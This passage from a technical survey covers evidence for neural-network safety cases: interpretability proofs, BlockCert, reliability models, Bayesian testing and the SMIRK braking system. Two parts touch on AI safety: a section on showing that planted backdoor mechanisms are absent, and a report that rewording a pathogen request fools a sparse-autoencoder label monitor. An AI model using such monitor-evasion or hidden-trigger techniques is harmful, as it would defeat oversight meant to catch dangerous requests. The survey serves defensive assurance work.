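Their experiment is much more modest and leaves pedestrians to future work. They trained a small network to distinguish 15 kinds of German traffic sign, with 98.2 percent accuracy, then used a classifier to look for the digits on speed limit signs in the network's third convolutional layer. The classifier had to examine a window large enough to cover the whole digit, since the lower halves of a 3 and a 5 look the same. They scored it by dividing the area where the digit's predicted and true positions overlap by the total area they cover. The best score for the digit 3 was 0.47, where 1 would be a perfect match.

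The experiment shows that the layer contains information about digits, but not that the network uses it. The two-input network from the earlier sections, with the constant 0.25 in its margin, illustrates the difference. When both hidden units are active,

$$h_1 + h_2 = 2x_1 - 1.4, \qquad m = h_1 - h_2 - 0.25 = 1.15 - 2x_2$$

A linear classifier with weights (1, 1) can therefore determine without error whether $x_1$ is above 1, although $x_1$ has no effect on the margin. Similarly, a pedestrian detector might contain information about wet roads just because wet roads appear in its images.

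Schwalbe and Schels describe a way to test whether a network uses a concept by measuring how fast the output changes when the hidden values move in the direction $w$. In the example, the gradient of $m$ with respect to the hidden units is (1, −1), and its dot product with (1, 1) is zero, so the test correctly finds that the concept is unused. But a gradient only describes the effect of very small changes. A stronger test would remove the information about legs from the hidden values, run the rest of the network and count how many more pedestrians it misses. Even then, real images may never produce the altered values.

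### Patterns of active neurons

A linear classifier finds a statistical association. Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, look for patterns of active and inactive neurons that imply a particular output, and then prove the implication. Their example has two inputs and two hidden layers:

$$N_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad N_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$$
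$$N_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5N_1 - 0.2N_2), \qquad N_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-0.5N_1 + 0.1N_2)$$

The score of class 1 is $N_3 - N_4$, and the score of class 2 is $N_4 - N_3$. If $N_1$ is active and $N_2$ is not, then $N_3$ equals $0.5N_1$, which is positive, and $N_4$ is zero, so class 1 has the higher score. This holds for every input with $x_1 > x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$, a quarter of the plane that is defined without choosing a centre or a radius.

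Patterns in later layers usually cover more inputs. Here, the network predicts class 1 whenever $N_3$ is active and $N_4$ is not. This pattern covers the input (1, 0), which the first pattern excludes because $N_2$ is active for that input.

Gopinath and colleagues applied this to one of the 45 ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which has six layers of 50 ReLUs. They recorded which neurons were active for 384,221 inputs and trained decision trees to predict the network's advice from those records. Each path through a tree gave a candidate pattern of active and inactive neurons. One candidate in the fifth layer, for the advice "clear of conflict", covered 109,417 of the inputs. Reluplex could not at first prove that every input matching the pattern receives this advice, so the researchers added neurons to the pattern until the proof succeeded. The final pattern specified the states of 48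 of the layer's 50 neurons.

The pattern also made other proofs faster. One rule requires the network to advise "clear of conflict" in certain encounters between distant, fast aircraft. Reluplex took about 31 minutes to prove this directly. Proving that these encounters always produce the pattern took 2 minutes, and proving that the pattern implies the advice took 5 minutes. For a second rule, the direct proof had timed out after 12 hours. Gopinath and colleagues split the proof into parallel jobs, the longest of which took 2 hours and 10 minutes.

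They also found that, at one particular distance and pair of angles, the speeds of the two aircraft do not affect the "clear of conflict" advice. Experts on the system confirmed that this was correct and said it was new to them. A rule like this can go directly into a safety case because an assessor can understand it, unlike a list of 48 neurons.

The output can be wrong even when the pattern has been proved. Gopinath and colleagues also extracted a pattern from an image of a handwritten 1 that a network had mislabelled as a 2, and used the pattern to generate many more images with the same wrong label.

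### What a robustness proof depends on

A verifier can prove that a network is robust around an image without showing which features of the image make the proof work. Banerjee, Singh and Singh (2023), in *Interpreting Robustness Proofs of Deep Neural Networks*, extract those features with a method they call SuPFEx. It works on the last hidden layer:

1. Use bound propagation to find the lowest value $l_i$ and highest value $u_i$ that each neuron can take anywhere in the norm ball.
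2. Give each neuron a priority of $|w_i| \cdot \max(|l_i|, |u_i|)$, where $w_i$ is the weight of that neuron in the margin.
3. Disconnect the half of the neurons with the lowest priority and try the proof again. If it succeeds, discard them for good. If it fails, keep the other half permanently and search the low-priority half for neurons to discard.
4. Repeat until every neuron is either kept or discarded.

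This needs only a few verifier runs, though it may not find the smallest set. To see what a remaining neuron responds to, Banerjee and colleagues average its gradient with respect to each pixel over 100 random images from the ball.

Banerjee and colleagues tested networks trained in four ways, on 500 images from each dataset. Certified training penalises loose bounds to make proofs easier, and one of the four methods combines it with adversarial training. The table shows the results for handwritten digits with a radius of 0.02. The last column summarises what the researchers saw in maps for a few representative images.

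| Training | Images proved robust | Neurons in last hidden layer | Average number kept | What the top neuron responds to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ordinary | 297 | 256 | 2.2 | the digit and parts of the background |
| adversarial | 410 | 1,000 | 5.6 | mainly the digit |
| certified | 482 | 128 | 5.8 | only some of the digit, little background |
| adversarial and certified | 447 | 250 | 7.4 | mainly the digit, most clearly |

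The proofs for the ordinary network therefore depended partly on background pixels, which Banerjee and colleagues call spurious features. Certified training removed most of the spurious features but also some meaningful ones. The same differences appeared on CIFAR-10 photographs. The choice of verifier made little difference for the robustly trained networks, where two verifiers agreed on the most important neuron in at least 97.8 percent of cases.

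The evidence about spurious features is weaker than the evidence about the number of neurons. People judged the maps by eye. The networks also came from different sources and had different designs, so training may not explain every difference. Background pixels can be relevant too. The empty space on the left of a 3 distinguishes it from an 8, so a good digit classifier should respond to it.

A network can satisfy a robustness claim but fail a relevance claim. Suppose a network diagnoses pneumonia whenever the average brightness of the pixels where a hospital's watermark appears is above 0.5. These pixels have a brightness of 0.9 on X-rays with the watermark and 0.1 on X-rays without it. If each pixel can change by at most 0.1, the average stays at least 0.8 with the watermark and at most 0.2 without it, so the diagnosis never changes. A verifier could prove this almost immediately because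 the calculation is so simple. The network would have an excellent robustness result without using the lungs. An assessor who receives a robustness proof should therefore ask which features the network depends on, or ask for a separate test of relevance.

### Compact proofs

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's weights what algorithm it has learned. Most of this work produces a description of the algorithm and supporting experiments. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) turns the description into a proof about the network's accuracy.

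Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each has about 8,300 weights and a single layer, which uses attention to take a weighted average of information from the four positions. By studying the weights, they found that the networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is smaller by 1, and then copy the number that gets the most attention. In the sequence (5, 40, 12, 9), nearly all the attention goes to 40.

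There are about 16.8 million possible sequences, so a network can be run on all of them. This takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations and gives the exact accuracy, which averages 99.92 percent. The next proof uses a little knowledge of how the network works. Because attention is an average, a network that picks 40 correctly in (5, 40, 5, 9), (12, 40, 12, 9) and the other sequences that mix fewer of these numbers will also pick it correctly in (5, 40, 12, 9). The proof therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers. With some other shortcuts, it needs only $2^{25}$ operations, about four million times fewer, and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.31 percent.

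Shorter proofs use more of the explanation, such as the fact that attention depends almost entirely on the size of each number. The best of these takes about $2^{21}$ operations but guarantees only 70.2 percent.

The guarantee weakens because the explanation is only approximately right, and the guarantee must cover the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. In one attempt, Gross and colleagues separately approximated three of the matrices that control attention. Each error was small, but the worst-case combined error was so much larger than the actual one that the guarantee became useless. They expect this to be a serious obstacle in deeper networks, where errors can build up over many layers.

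The work required for a short proof grows slowly as sequences get longer. With sequences of five numbers instead of four, running every sequence would take about 80 times as much work, while the proof based on three different numbers would take about 1.6 times as much. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that a proof's length and the strength of its guarantee also provide a way to score the explanation itself.

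Gross and colleagues did not prove anything about networks with more than one layer or about real tasks. Their transformers also lack the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) that do much of the computation in a language model.

### BlockCert

*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) works with real language models, but its guarantees are much weaker. A transformer is a stack of blocks, each updating the values it receives from the one before. BlockCert rewrites each block in a simple, explicit format, runs this version on a set of prompts and compares its output with the original block's. A certificate records the errors and a cryptographic fingerprint of the files, so that anyone can repeat the comparison.

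Andric tested GPT-2 small, all 22 blocks of TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and three blocks of Llama-3.2-3B. Replacing all of TinyLlama's blocks changed its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 0.00006 from 253.16.

The replacement blocks contain copies of the original weights, so the experiment confirms that the copying worked but does not explain what any block does. The certificates also cover only the tested prompts, and the larger TinyLlama set has ten prompts totaling 251 tokens (words or parts of words).

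Andric also proves a theorem, checked by computer in Lean, that combines errors in single blocks into a bound for the whole model:

$$\|\hat F(x) - F(x)\| \le \sum_{i} \varepsilon_i \prod_{j > i} L_j$$

Here $F$ is the original model, $\hat F$ is the copy, $\varepsilon_i$ is the largest error in block $i$, and $L_j$ is the largest factor by which block $j$ can magnify a difference in its input. The theorem is correct, but it needs values of $\varepsilon_i$ that hold for every input, and Andric has measured them only on the prompts. The estimates of $L_j$ for five TinyLlama blocks are also very large, between 160,000 and 600,000. If the other blocks are similar, an error of 0.002 in the first block alone gives a bound above $10^{106}$, while the largest error Andric observed was about 2.

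The fingerprints could still be useful in a safety case because they let an assessor confirm that the developers tested the same weights that the system will run.

### Results from 2026

Proofs based on a network's internal mechanisms still worked only on small models in August 2026, according to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026). The main advance that year was proofs that cover whole regions of inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) look for circuits, which are parts of a network that can do a task alone while the rest is held at fixed values. A verifier proves that the circuit's output stays within $\delta$ of the full network's for every input in a norm ball. They did this for image classifiers of the size that verifiers can usually handle, and found that tiny changes to the input could break circuits that older methods had found from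 samples.

A proved circuit may not be the only explanation. In one example, inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each 0 or 1, and the network combines six components with exclusive or, which outputs 1 when an odd number of the components are 1. The result always equals $x_2$. One component equals $x_2$, so it forms a complete circuit on its own. Another component equals $x_1$ and a third equals the exclusive or of $x_1$ and $x_2$, and these two together also give $x_2$. Neither circuit has a part that can be removed, yet only the second uses $x_1$. A safety case that presents one circuit should therefore not imply that the network has no other way of producing the answer.

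*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) similarly extends observations about attention. Its methods can certify, for instance, that the same few words get the most attention throughout a set of small disturbances.

The furthest attempt for language models is *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026). A single neuron in these models often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to reproduce the values in one layer using many more units, only a few of which are active at a time. They label each unit by the text that activates it and use these labels to interpret the language model.

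Ladner and Althoff show that rewording a text can change the labels even if its meaning stays the same. In their example, a request about cultivating a pathogen first activates units related to pathogens. After a small change of wording, the most active units relate to workplace culture, and a monitor based on the labels would let the request through. They also replaced single words with synonyms and measured the overlap between the 20 most active units before and after, where 1 means no change. The overlap was 0.27 in the worst layer of GPT-2's autoencoder and between 0.37 and 0.70 for the other models and stand-ins they tested. Some of this instability comes from the language model itself, which changed its next-word prediction after 21 percent of such replacements.

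They also used a verifier to bound the difference between the stand-in and the real layer over a whole set of rephrased inputs. Taking these bounds into account when training the autoencoder for one middle layer of GPT-2 reduced the bound by about 90 percent. But the proof guaranteed only that two or three of the 20 most active units would remain among the top 20.

Each proof covers one layer. These proofs can be joined into a proof about the whole model only if every possible output of one layer falls inside the set of inputs verified for the next. For the middle layer, that set was still about five times too small, so nobody has proved such a result for all of GPT-2, a 2019 model far smaller than current ones.

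### Showing that a dangerous mechanism is absent

Ordinary tests can miss a planted mechanism, such as one that makes a traffic-sign network respond to a small yellow sticker. Many researchers hope that internal evidence could rule out such a mechanism. If engineers understood every mechanism in the network and none responded to stickers, they would not need to guess what the trigger looks like.

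The objection is that an incomplete explanation cannot show that a dangerous mechanism is absent, because the mechanism may be in the part left out. Ladner and Althoff acknowledge this limitation in their own method. Even a stand-in that closely matches the model may have too few units to represent an unsafe feature.

A hidden mechanism is also especially easy to leave out. Suppose someone adds a third unit to the two-input network:

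$$h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 3), \qquad m' = m - 10h_3$$

If $x_1 + x_2$ never exceeds 3 in ordinary use, $h_3$ is zero on every ordinary input, so an explanation that includes only $h_1$ and $h_2$ matches the network exactly on those inputs. But at (3, 0.5) the explanation predicts a margin of 0.15, while the real margin is −4.85. Measuring fidelity on ordinary inputs would not reveal this error.

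Searching only part of a network can miss a mechanism elsewhere in it. Andric weakened or removed the MLPs in three blocks of Llama-3.2-3B and found no effect on how the model answered 24 harmless and harmful requests. Andric points out that the model may still have a mechanism for refusing, because the search covered only a few components.

One reply is that a proof can account for what the explanation leaves out. A compact proof assumes the worst case for every unexplained part, so a hidden mechanism cannot make the guarantee false. This answers the objection in principle, but the guarantee is about average accuracy, and the 95.31 percent bound for the small transformers allows errors on nearly 790,000 sequences. A proof would have to cover every relevant input to rule out a trigger, and no proof based on an explanation has done this for a large network.

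Ladner and Althoff instead reply that if the gap between a stand-in and the model stays large despite more training, the stand-in probably has too few units, and developers can add more. A persistent large gap is a useful warning sign, but a small gap is not equally reassuring. In the two-input example, the gap is zero on any set that excludes inputs with $x_1 + x_2$ above 3.

Developers could also choose a network simple enough to explain completely. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) takes this approach after attempts to find checkable circuits in trained models failed. It builds small circuits so that a solver can decide whether a short program describes them exactly, and does not try to verify arbitrary language models. The approach could work for a small component with a narrow job, such as a monitor that checks a larger network.

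For other networks, a safety case could more realistically state the probability that a mechanism is absent. A separate team could plant mechanisms in copies of the network and ask the developers to find them without telling them where they are. Finding all of 59 independently planted mechanisms would show with 95 percent confidence that the developers' method finds at least 95 percent of mechanisms of that kind. The safety case would still need a side-claim that a real attacker's mechanism would be no harder to find than the planted ones.

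## From robustness at single inputs to a failure probability

A fault tree needs one number for the whole network, such as a pmi of at most 0.0001, whereas robustness methods mostly give results for one input or one small region. Dong and colleagues describe a reliability model that combines many local results into a pmi:

1. Divide the input space into cells, each small enough that all the inputs in it should have the same true label.
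2. For each cell $i$, estimate the probability $\mathrm{Op}_i$ that the next input in use falls inside it.
3. Estimate the cell's error rate $\lambda_i$, which is the share of its inputs that the network mislabels.
4. Multiply the two numbers for each cell and add up the results:

$$\lambda = \sum_{i} \mathrm{Op}_i\,\lambda_i$$

For example, suppose an underwater classifier has only three cells. Clear water accounts for 70 percent of its images, and it mislabels one in 1,000 of them. Hazy water accounts for 20 percent, with one error in 100, and murky water for 10 percent, with one error in five. The pmi is then

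$$0.7 \times 0.001 + 0.2 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.0227$$

The unweighted mean of the three error rates is 0.0703, about three times too high, because it gives murky images a weight of one third. Murky water causes 88 percent of the expected errors in the weighted sum, so better training would help most there. If the vehicle moves to murkier water, the engineers only have to change the weights.

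Cells as broad as "murky water" would contain images of many different objects, so real cells have to be far smaller.

### A square with 62,500 cells

*Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) presents an earlier version of the model and applies it to a challenge from the rail company Siemens Mobility. The task is to train a network to sort points in a unit square into two classes, and then to state an upper bound on the network's pmi. Each point could represent a red or green traffic light.

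They used the distances between points with different labels to estimate that a cell 0.004 wide would contain only one true label. This gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.

The weights come from kernel density estimation, which places a small bell-shaped hill at every data point and adds up the hills. The height of the resulting surface at the centre of a cell, multiplied by the cell's area, gives the probability that the next point falls in that cell.

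To estimate each cell's error rate, they drew random points from the cell and counted how many the network got wrong. This requires a true label for the cell. If all the data points in the cell had the same label, they used that label. If the labels differed, they cautiously set the error rate to 1. If the cell contained no data, they ran the network on random points from the cell and took the network's most common answer as the true label.

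They also tested the model on two artificial datasets, one with sparse data and one with dense data.

| Dataset | Cells | Error on test points | Mean cell error | Estimated pmi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Siemens challenge | 62,500 | 0.0180 | 0.002982 | 0.004891 |
| Sparse data | 62,500 | 0.0800 | 0.008025 | 0.008290 |
| Dense data | 250,000 | 0.0079 | 0.004739 | 0.005249 |

In the Siemens example, most of the data lie near the middle of the square. The boundary between the classes is also there, and the network makes most of its mistakes near it. The estimated pmi is therefore higher than the mean cell error, which is the effect the weights should capture.

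The gap between the estimated pmi and the test error is more worrying. The model assumes that the data represent the operational profile. If the test points also represent it, the share that the network mislabels is a direct estimate of the pmi. That share is 3.7 times the model's estimate for the Siemens example, and nearly ten times for the sparse data.

The low mean cell error, from which Zhao and colleagues conclude that the network is robust, is more likely due to the way the model labels empty cells. Suppose a network classifies every red light in thick fog as green, and the dataset has no foggy images. The majority vote in each foggy cell is then "green", the network's output at every random point matches it, and the cell gets an error rate of 0 although the true rate is 1. If 1 percent of the images in use are foggy red lights, the estimated pmi is too low by 0.01.

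The table fits this explanation. The gap is largest for the sparse data, where more cells are empty, and smallest for the dense data, where the test error is only 1.5 times the estimate. In the Siemens example, the network mislabels 0.05 percent of its training points, so most of its errors probably occur away from the training data, where the vote makes the estimate miss them.

The vote requires the network to be more accurate than random guessing in every cell. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption if the network performs very badly in some regions, and suggest finding those regions and paying people to label them. A safety case could instead give every unlabelled cell an error rate of 1. This would produce an upper bound, but with sparse data the bound would be too high to be useful.

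### An upper bound that does not follow from the formula

Each weight and error rate is an estimate, so the pmi has a margin of error. Zhao and colleagues calculate a mean $\mathbb{E}[\lambda]$ and a variance $\mathbb{V}[\lambda]$, and define the upper bound with 97.5 percent confidence as

$$\mathbb{E}[\lambda] + 1.96\sqrt{\mathbb{V}[\lambda]}$$

For the Siemens example, they print a variance of 0.000004 and an upper bound of 0.004899, and Dong and colleagues repeat this bound in their 2021 preprint. The two numbers are inconsistent, because the square root of 0.000004 is 0.002 and the formula therefore gives an upper bound of about 0.0088. The printed bound results from adding 1.96 times the variance instead of 1.96 times the standard deviation.

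Either someone left out the square root, or the column labelled variance contains standard deviations. The second is quite possible, because if the estimates for 62,500 cells really were independent, their errors would largely cancel out and leave a standard deviation far below 0.002. But the upper bound would then be only 0.2 percent above the estimate, which is hard to believe when the test error is 3.7 times as high.

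The estimates are far from independent. Each hill in the density estimate has a standard deviation of 0.2, the width of 50 cells, so if the weight of one cell is too low, the weights of its neighbours probably are too. The cells with errors lie close together along the boundary between the classes, so mistakes in their weights add up instead of cancelling. A safety case should therefore not rely on either 0.004899 or 0.0088 as an upper bound.

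### From two inputs to 784 pixels

It is impossible to examine every cell when the inputs are images. MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels per image, each between 0 and 1. In a ball of radius 0.3, each pixel can vary over a range of at most 0.6, so the ball fills at most

$$0.6^{784} \approx 10^{-174}$$

of the pixel space. Covering the whole space would take about $10^{174}$ balls, and almost all of them would contain nothing but static.

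Zhao and colleagues therefore work in a compressed space. They train a variational autoencoder, in which one network reduces each image to a short list of numbers (8 for an MNIST digit, 16 for a CIFAR-10 photograph) and another rebuilds the image from the list. They estimate the operational profile in this smaller space and keep only the most probable cells, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10. For each cell, they sample many images and use multilevel splitting to estimate the error rate in a ball of pixel changes around each image. Dong and colleagues also sample balls through a compressed space.

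The unexamined cells then need an assumed error rate. Zhao and colleagues suggest covering, for example, 99 percent of the operational profile and giving the remaining cells either an error rate of 1 or the average rate of the examined cells. With the first choice, the pmi cannot fall below 0.01, which is 100 times the limit in the fault tree example for the underwater vehicle. The second choice is probably too optimistic, because the network has usually had less training on rare inputs.

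The choice of balls also greatly affects the result. The 2021 workshop paper estimates a pmi of 0.0365 for an MNIST network with a test error of 0.0235. For a network with the same training and test errors, Dong and colleagues report a pmi of 0.000474, which is 77 times lower. The lower estimate is about a fiftieth of the test error, so it is not credible as a failure rate if the test images resemble those the network receives in use.

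For CIFAR-10, Dong and colleagues estimate a pmi of 0.3152 after normal training and 0.0968 after adversarial training. The second network would not necessarily make a third as many mistakes on ordinary photographs, because the estimates give a lot of weight to images with random noise in every pixel, and adversarial training reduces errors on such images. In the workshop paper, the CIFAR-10 network mislabels 8.5 percent of ordinary test photographs but has an estimated pmi of 23.4 percent.

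In a case study of a ground vehicle, adversarial training reduced the network's precision, the share of its detections that are correct, from 0.99 to 0.80. Training that improves robustness can therefore put reliability at risk. An engineer choosing between the networks with and without adversarial training would need a pmi for each, based on disturbances that the vehicle's own camera produces.

One MNIST ball shows why the model uses statistical estimates as well as proofs. A verifier could not certify the ball, but the estimated error rate inside it was about $10^{-19}$. At that rate, a classifier that received 30 images a second from this ball would make about one error every ten billion years. If engineers assumed that every input in an uncertified ball causes an error, a single ball with 0.01 percent of the operational profile would reach the limit of 0.0001. The estimate is therefore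 much more useful than the verifier's result for calculating a pmi.

### Whether the data match the vehicle's surroundings

Developers often collect similar numbers of images for each class so that the network learns all of them well. An underwater vehicle's training set might contain equal numbers of images of pipes, cables and ladders, even though the vehicle spends nearly all its time looking at pipes. A density estimate from those images would give the wrong weights for calculating the failure probability. This is one of the easier problems to fix, because the weights can come from simulations, expert adjustments to the data or unlabelled recordings of earlier missions.

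The distribution of inputs inside each cell is harder to establish. The model treats all inputs in a cell as equally likely, which Zhao and colleagues defend by arguing that inputs so close together differ only by noise. But uniform noise changes each pixel separately, so it doesn't represent real variation in lighting, which changes many pixels together in a regular way. Zhao and colleagues accept that a safety case has to justify the choice of distribution.

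Because the model depends on so many assumptions, it is more convincing as a way to compare networks or find weak regions than as the only evidence for a failure rate. Its estimate could still be a starting point for tests on real inputs, which is partly what Zhao and colleagues intended.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Without prior information, it takes about 30,000 failure-free tests to show that a failure rate is below 0.0001. Bayesian inference can reduce this number by using what engineers already believe about the network.

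Bayesian inference starts from a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible failure rates. A network with failure rate $x$ passes $n$ independent tests with probability $(1-x)^n$, so each passed test makes low failure rates more probable and high ones less probable. The prior is hard to justify, because engineers might be able to defend a statement such as "we are 90 percent confident that the failure rate is at most $10^{-5}$", but not a complete distribution. A common shortcut treats all failure rates as equally likely, but this adds assumptions that nobody has justified, and they can strongly affect the result when tests produce few or no failures.

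*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. The method uses the prior that least supports the safety claim, out of all those that fit the engineers' limited knowledge.

Suppose the engineers believe with probability $\theta$ that the failure rate is at most $\varepsilon$, and want to claim that it is at most a larger number $p$. If no test fails, the worst prior has just two possible failure rates:

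- With probability $\theta$, the rate is exactly $\varepsilon$, the highest value that fits the belief.
- With probability $1 - \theta$, the rate is just above $p$. A network that only narrowly violates the claim is more likely to pass all the tests than one that violates it badly.

After $n$ tests without a failure, confidence in the claim is at least

$$c = \frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

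To reach 95 percent confidence in $p = 10^{-4}$ from 90 percent confidence in $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, solve for $n$:

$$n = \frac{\ln\!\left(\dfrac{0.95 \times 0.1}{0.05 \times 0.9}\right)}{\ln\!\left(\dfrac{1 - 10^{-5}}{1 - 10^{-4}}\right)} \approx \frac{0.747}{0.00009} \approx 8{,}300$$

The number of tests depends heavily on the prior confidence:

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most $10^{-5}$ | Failure-free tests for 95% confidence in $10^{-4}$ |
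| --- | --- |
| 10% | 57,100 |
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 80% | 17,300 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | 0 |

If the engineers are already 95 percent confident in the claim, they need no tests. If their prior confidence is below about 56 percent, the method requires more tests than the calculation without a prior, because a weak belief leaves room for a very unfavourable prior. The two calculations define confidence differently, so this does not mean that a little prior knowledge is worse than none.

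The same method can reduce the amount of road testing that self-driving cars need. According to a RAND Corporation study, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95 percent confidence that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. Zhao and colleagues calculate that 69 million miles are enough for someone who is already 90 percent confident that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers. Someone with 10 percent prior confidence would need 476 million. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise concludes that high prior confidence could make the testing feasible.

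However, no amount of testing can support a bound lower than $\varepsilon$. After a billion successes, an engineer with the 90 percent belief could not claim a failure rate below $10^{-6}$, because the worst prior gives no probability to rates that low. Only further prior evidence about lower rates would change this.

### Failures, long runs and updates

A single failure can greatly increase the number of tests required. In the example with 8,300 tests, if one test fails and the engineers consider any failure rate down to $10^{-15}$ possible, the formula for one failure requires about 261,000 tests in total. The worst prior now places the 90 percent at $10^{-15}$ instead of $10^{-5}$, because a failure is stronger evidence of a bad network when a good one would almost never fail. If the engineers can show that the rate cannot be below $10^{-7}$, the total falls to about 77,000.

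*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) finds that the result can be even worse when a network can fail in two ways. Its example is a monitor that decides whether to override a self-driving car's planned action, and that can either intervene needlessly or fail to intervene when it should. Suppose the assessor has 90 percent confidence that the total failure rate is low, and assumes a minimum for that total but not for each kind of failure. These assumptions allow a monitor with a low total failure rate that never intervenes needlessly. If the worst prior places the whole 90 percent on this possibility, a single needless intervention rules it out, and confidence in the claim drops to zero and stays there however many successes follow.

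If the log records that a failure occurred but not its type, the usual calculation gives a finite number of further successful tests needed to recover confidence. Less detailed data can therefore make confidence look easier to recover, which Salako and Muhammad warn can lead to dangerously optimistic claims. They recommend calculating the result for every combination of failure types that fits the log and using the lowest. A minimum rate for each type makes recovery possible, but in one of their examples it still takes about $10^{13}$ further successes, a thousand times more than the calculation that ignores the types gives.

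A confidence of zero after one failure shows that the assessor's prior knowledge was too limited to rule out a very unfavourable interpretation, not that the monitor is necessarily bad. An assessor should therefore work out before testing how one failure of each type would affect the claim.

More successes can also reduce confidence if the tests may not be independent. In another of Salako and Muhammad's examples, the worst-case confidence first rises with the number of successes and then falls towards zero. A very long run without a failure might mean only that conditions stayed easy. For example, an underwater vehicle could pass every test during three months in clear water, then fail repeatedly when the water turns murky.

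Retraining the network raises a similar problem. Zhao and colleagues consider a car whose first version has completed the 69 million miles without a fatality. If engineers are certain that a new version is no more dangerous, it needs no further testing. If they are 99 percent confident, it needs about 19 million more miles, and if they are 80 percent confident, it needs about 170 million, more than the first version needed from the start. The first version started with 90 percent prior confidence that it met an ambitious target, while the evidence for the new version depends on a comparison with the first that may be wrong.

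### What could justify the 90 percent

The most direct evidence would be a record of similar networks. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking what fraction of comparable systems, verified in a comparable way, turned out to have no safety faults after long use. But showing with 95 percent confidence that a single earlier network had a failure rate of at most $10^{-5}$ takes about 300,000 tests without a failure. The low figure of 8,300 therefore depends on someone having already tested other networks far more, and on the new network resembling them.

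Formal verification is another possible source. Zhao and colleagues, in their safety framework for neural networks, consider a network whose inputs lie along a line and are all equally likely. A verifier proves that the network's answer is constant within intervals around known examples. If those intervals cover 99.999 percent of the line and each example's label is correct throughout its interval, the failure rate is at most $10^{-5}$. The engineers then choose $\theta$ to reflect their doubts about the verifier and the labels. Zhao and colleagues describe choosing $\theta$ rigorously as an open challenge.

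This does not carry over to images. Even if a verifier proved robustness in a ball of radius 0.3 around all 70,000 MNIST images, the balls would cover at most about $10^{-169}$ of the pixel space. The uncovered share would be almost exactly 1, so the proofs would give no useful upper bound on the failure rate. Weighting the space by the operational profile would help only if new images often fell inside the balls. But a newly written 7 will usually differ from every 7 in MNIST by more than 0.3 in at least one pixel, because moving a pen stroke slightly can turn a black pixel white.

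The reliability model avoids this problem by estimating error rates in a sample of balls, but the sample does not directly establish the error rates outside those balls. The model's two MNIST estimates also differ by a factor of 77, which is a strong reason not to base 90 percent confidence on the model alone. Engineers who use it must not count the same images both as support for the prior and among the 8,300 tests.

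In practice, someone will probably have to combine several kinds of evidence by judgement. Salako and Muhammad recommend formal expert elicitation, in which experts review test results, the development process and experience with similar systems. An interviewer might then describe possible successes and failures and ask how surprising each would be. Nuclear risk assessments have used elicitation where data were lacking. Elicitation makes the reasoning easier to inspect and reduces some biases, but one expert may still reasonably arrive at 80 percent and another at 90. If the engineers cannot justify 90 percent over 80, they should use 80 and run 17,300 tests instead of 8,300.

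The strongest case for high prior confidence often comes from a part of the system that contains no neural network. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a simple safety subsystem that stops a car, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. For the underwater vehicle, this could be a sonar device that stops it automatically. The 90 percent would then apply to the vehicle keeping its distance rather than to the classifier, so the tests would have to count the times the vehicle came too close rather than the images the network mislabelled.

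## Safety cases built with this evidence

### SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency brake

SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that a group of Swedish companies and a research institute built in a driving simulator. They published the software, the test data and the whole safety argument. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* describes the safety case as the first fully transparent one for a machine learning component in a driver-assistance system.

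A radar detects an object in the car's path. If the car would hit it within four seconds, a neural network with about 7.5 million parameters checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, then compresses and reconstructs the part of the image around the object. It reconstructs unfamiliar objects badly, so the car does not brake if the reconstruction error is above a threshold. The team limited the system to rural roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with at most one pedestrian and no other traffic.

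The hazard analysis found two hazards. The car may miss a pedestrian, in which case the driver can still brake, or it may brake hard for something else, in which case the driver can do nothing. The performance requirements therefore allow the system to miss up to 7 percent of pedestrians within 50 metres, but limit it to one false alarm per 1,000 images within 80 metres. The robustness requirements are for the system to recognise upright pedestrians whatever their pose, size or appearance, and do not specify a norm ball or any other set of disturbances. The evidence that the system meets them is the network's score on groups of test images, such as running pedestrians and children.

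Engineers who had not worked on the network ran the final test on 208,884 images. The images show three simulated people who were not in the training data (a businesswoman, a boy and a male construction worker), as well as cubes and pyramids.

| Measure | Limit | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False alarms per image within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |

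The network alone fails the false-alarm requirement, so the argument depends on the anomaly detector. The detector removed 307 false alarms but caused 2,762 additional misses. About half of the network's false alarms were pyramids. The rest were mostly children whom the network had detected but located inaccurately, and braking for them would have been right.

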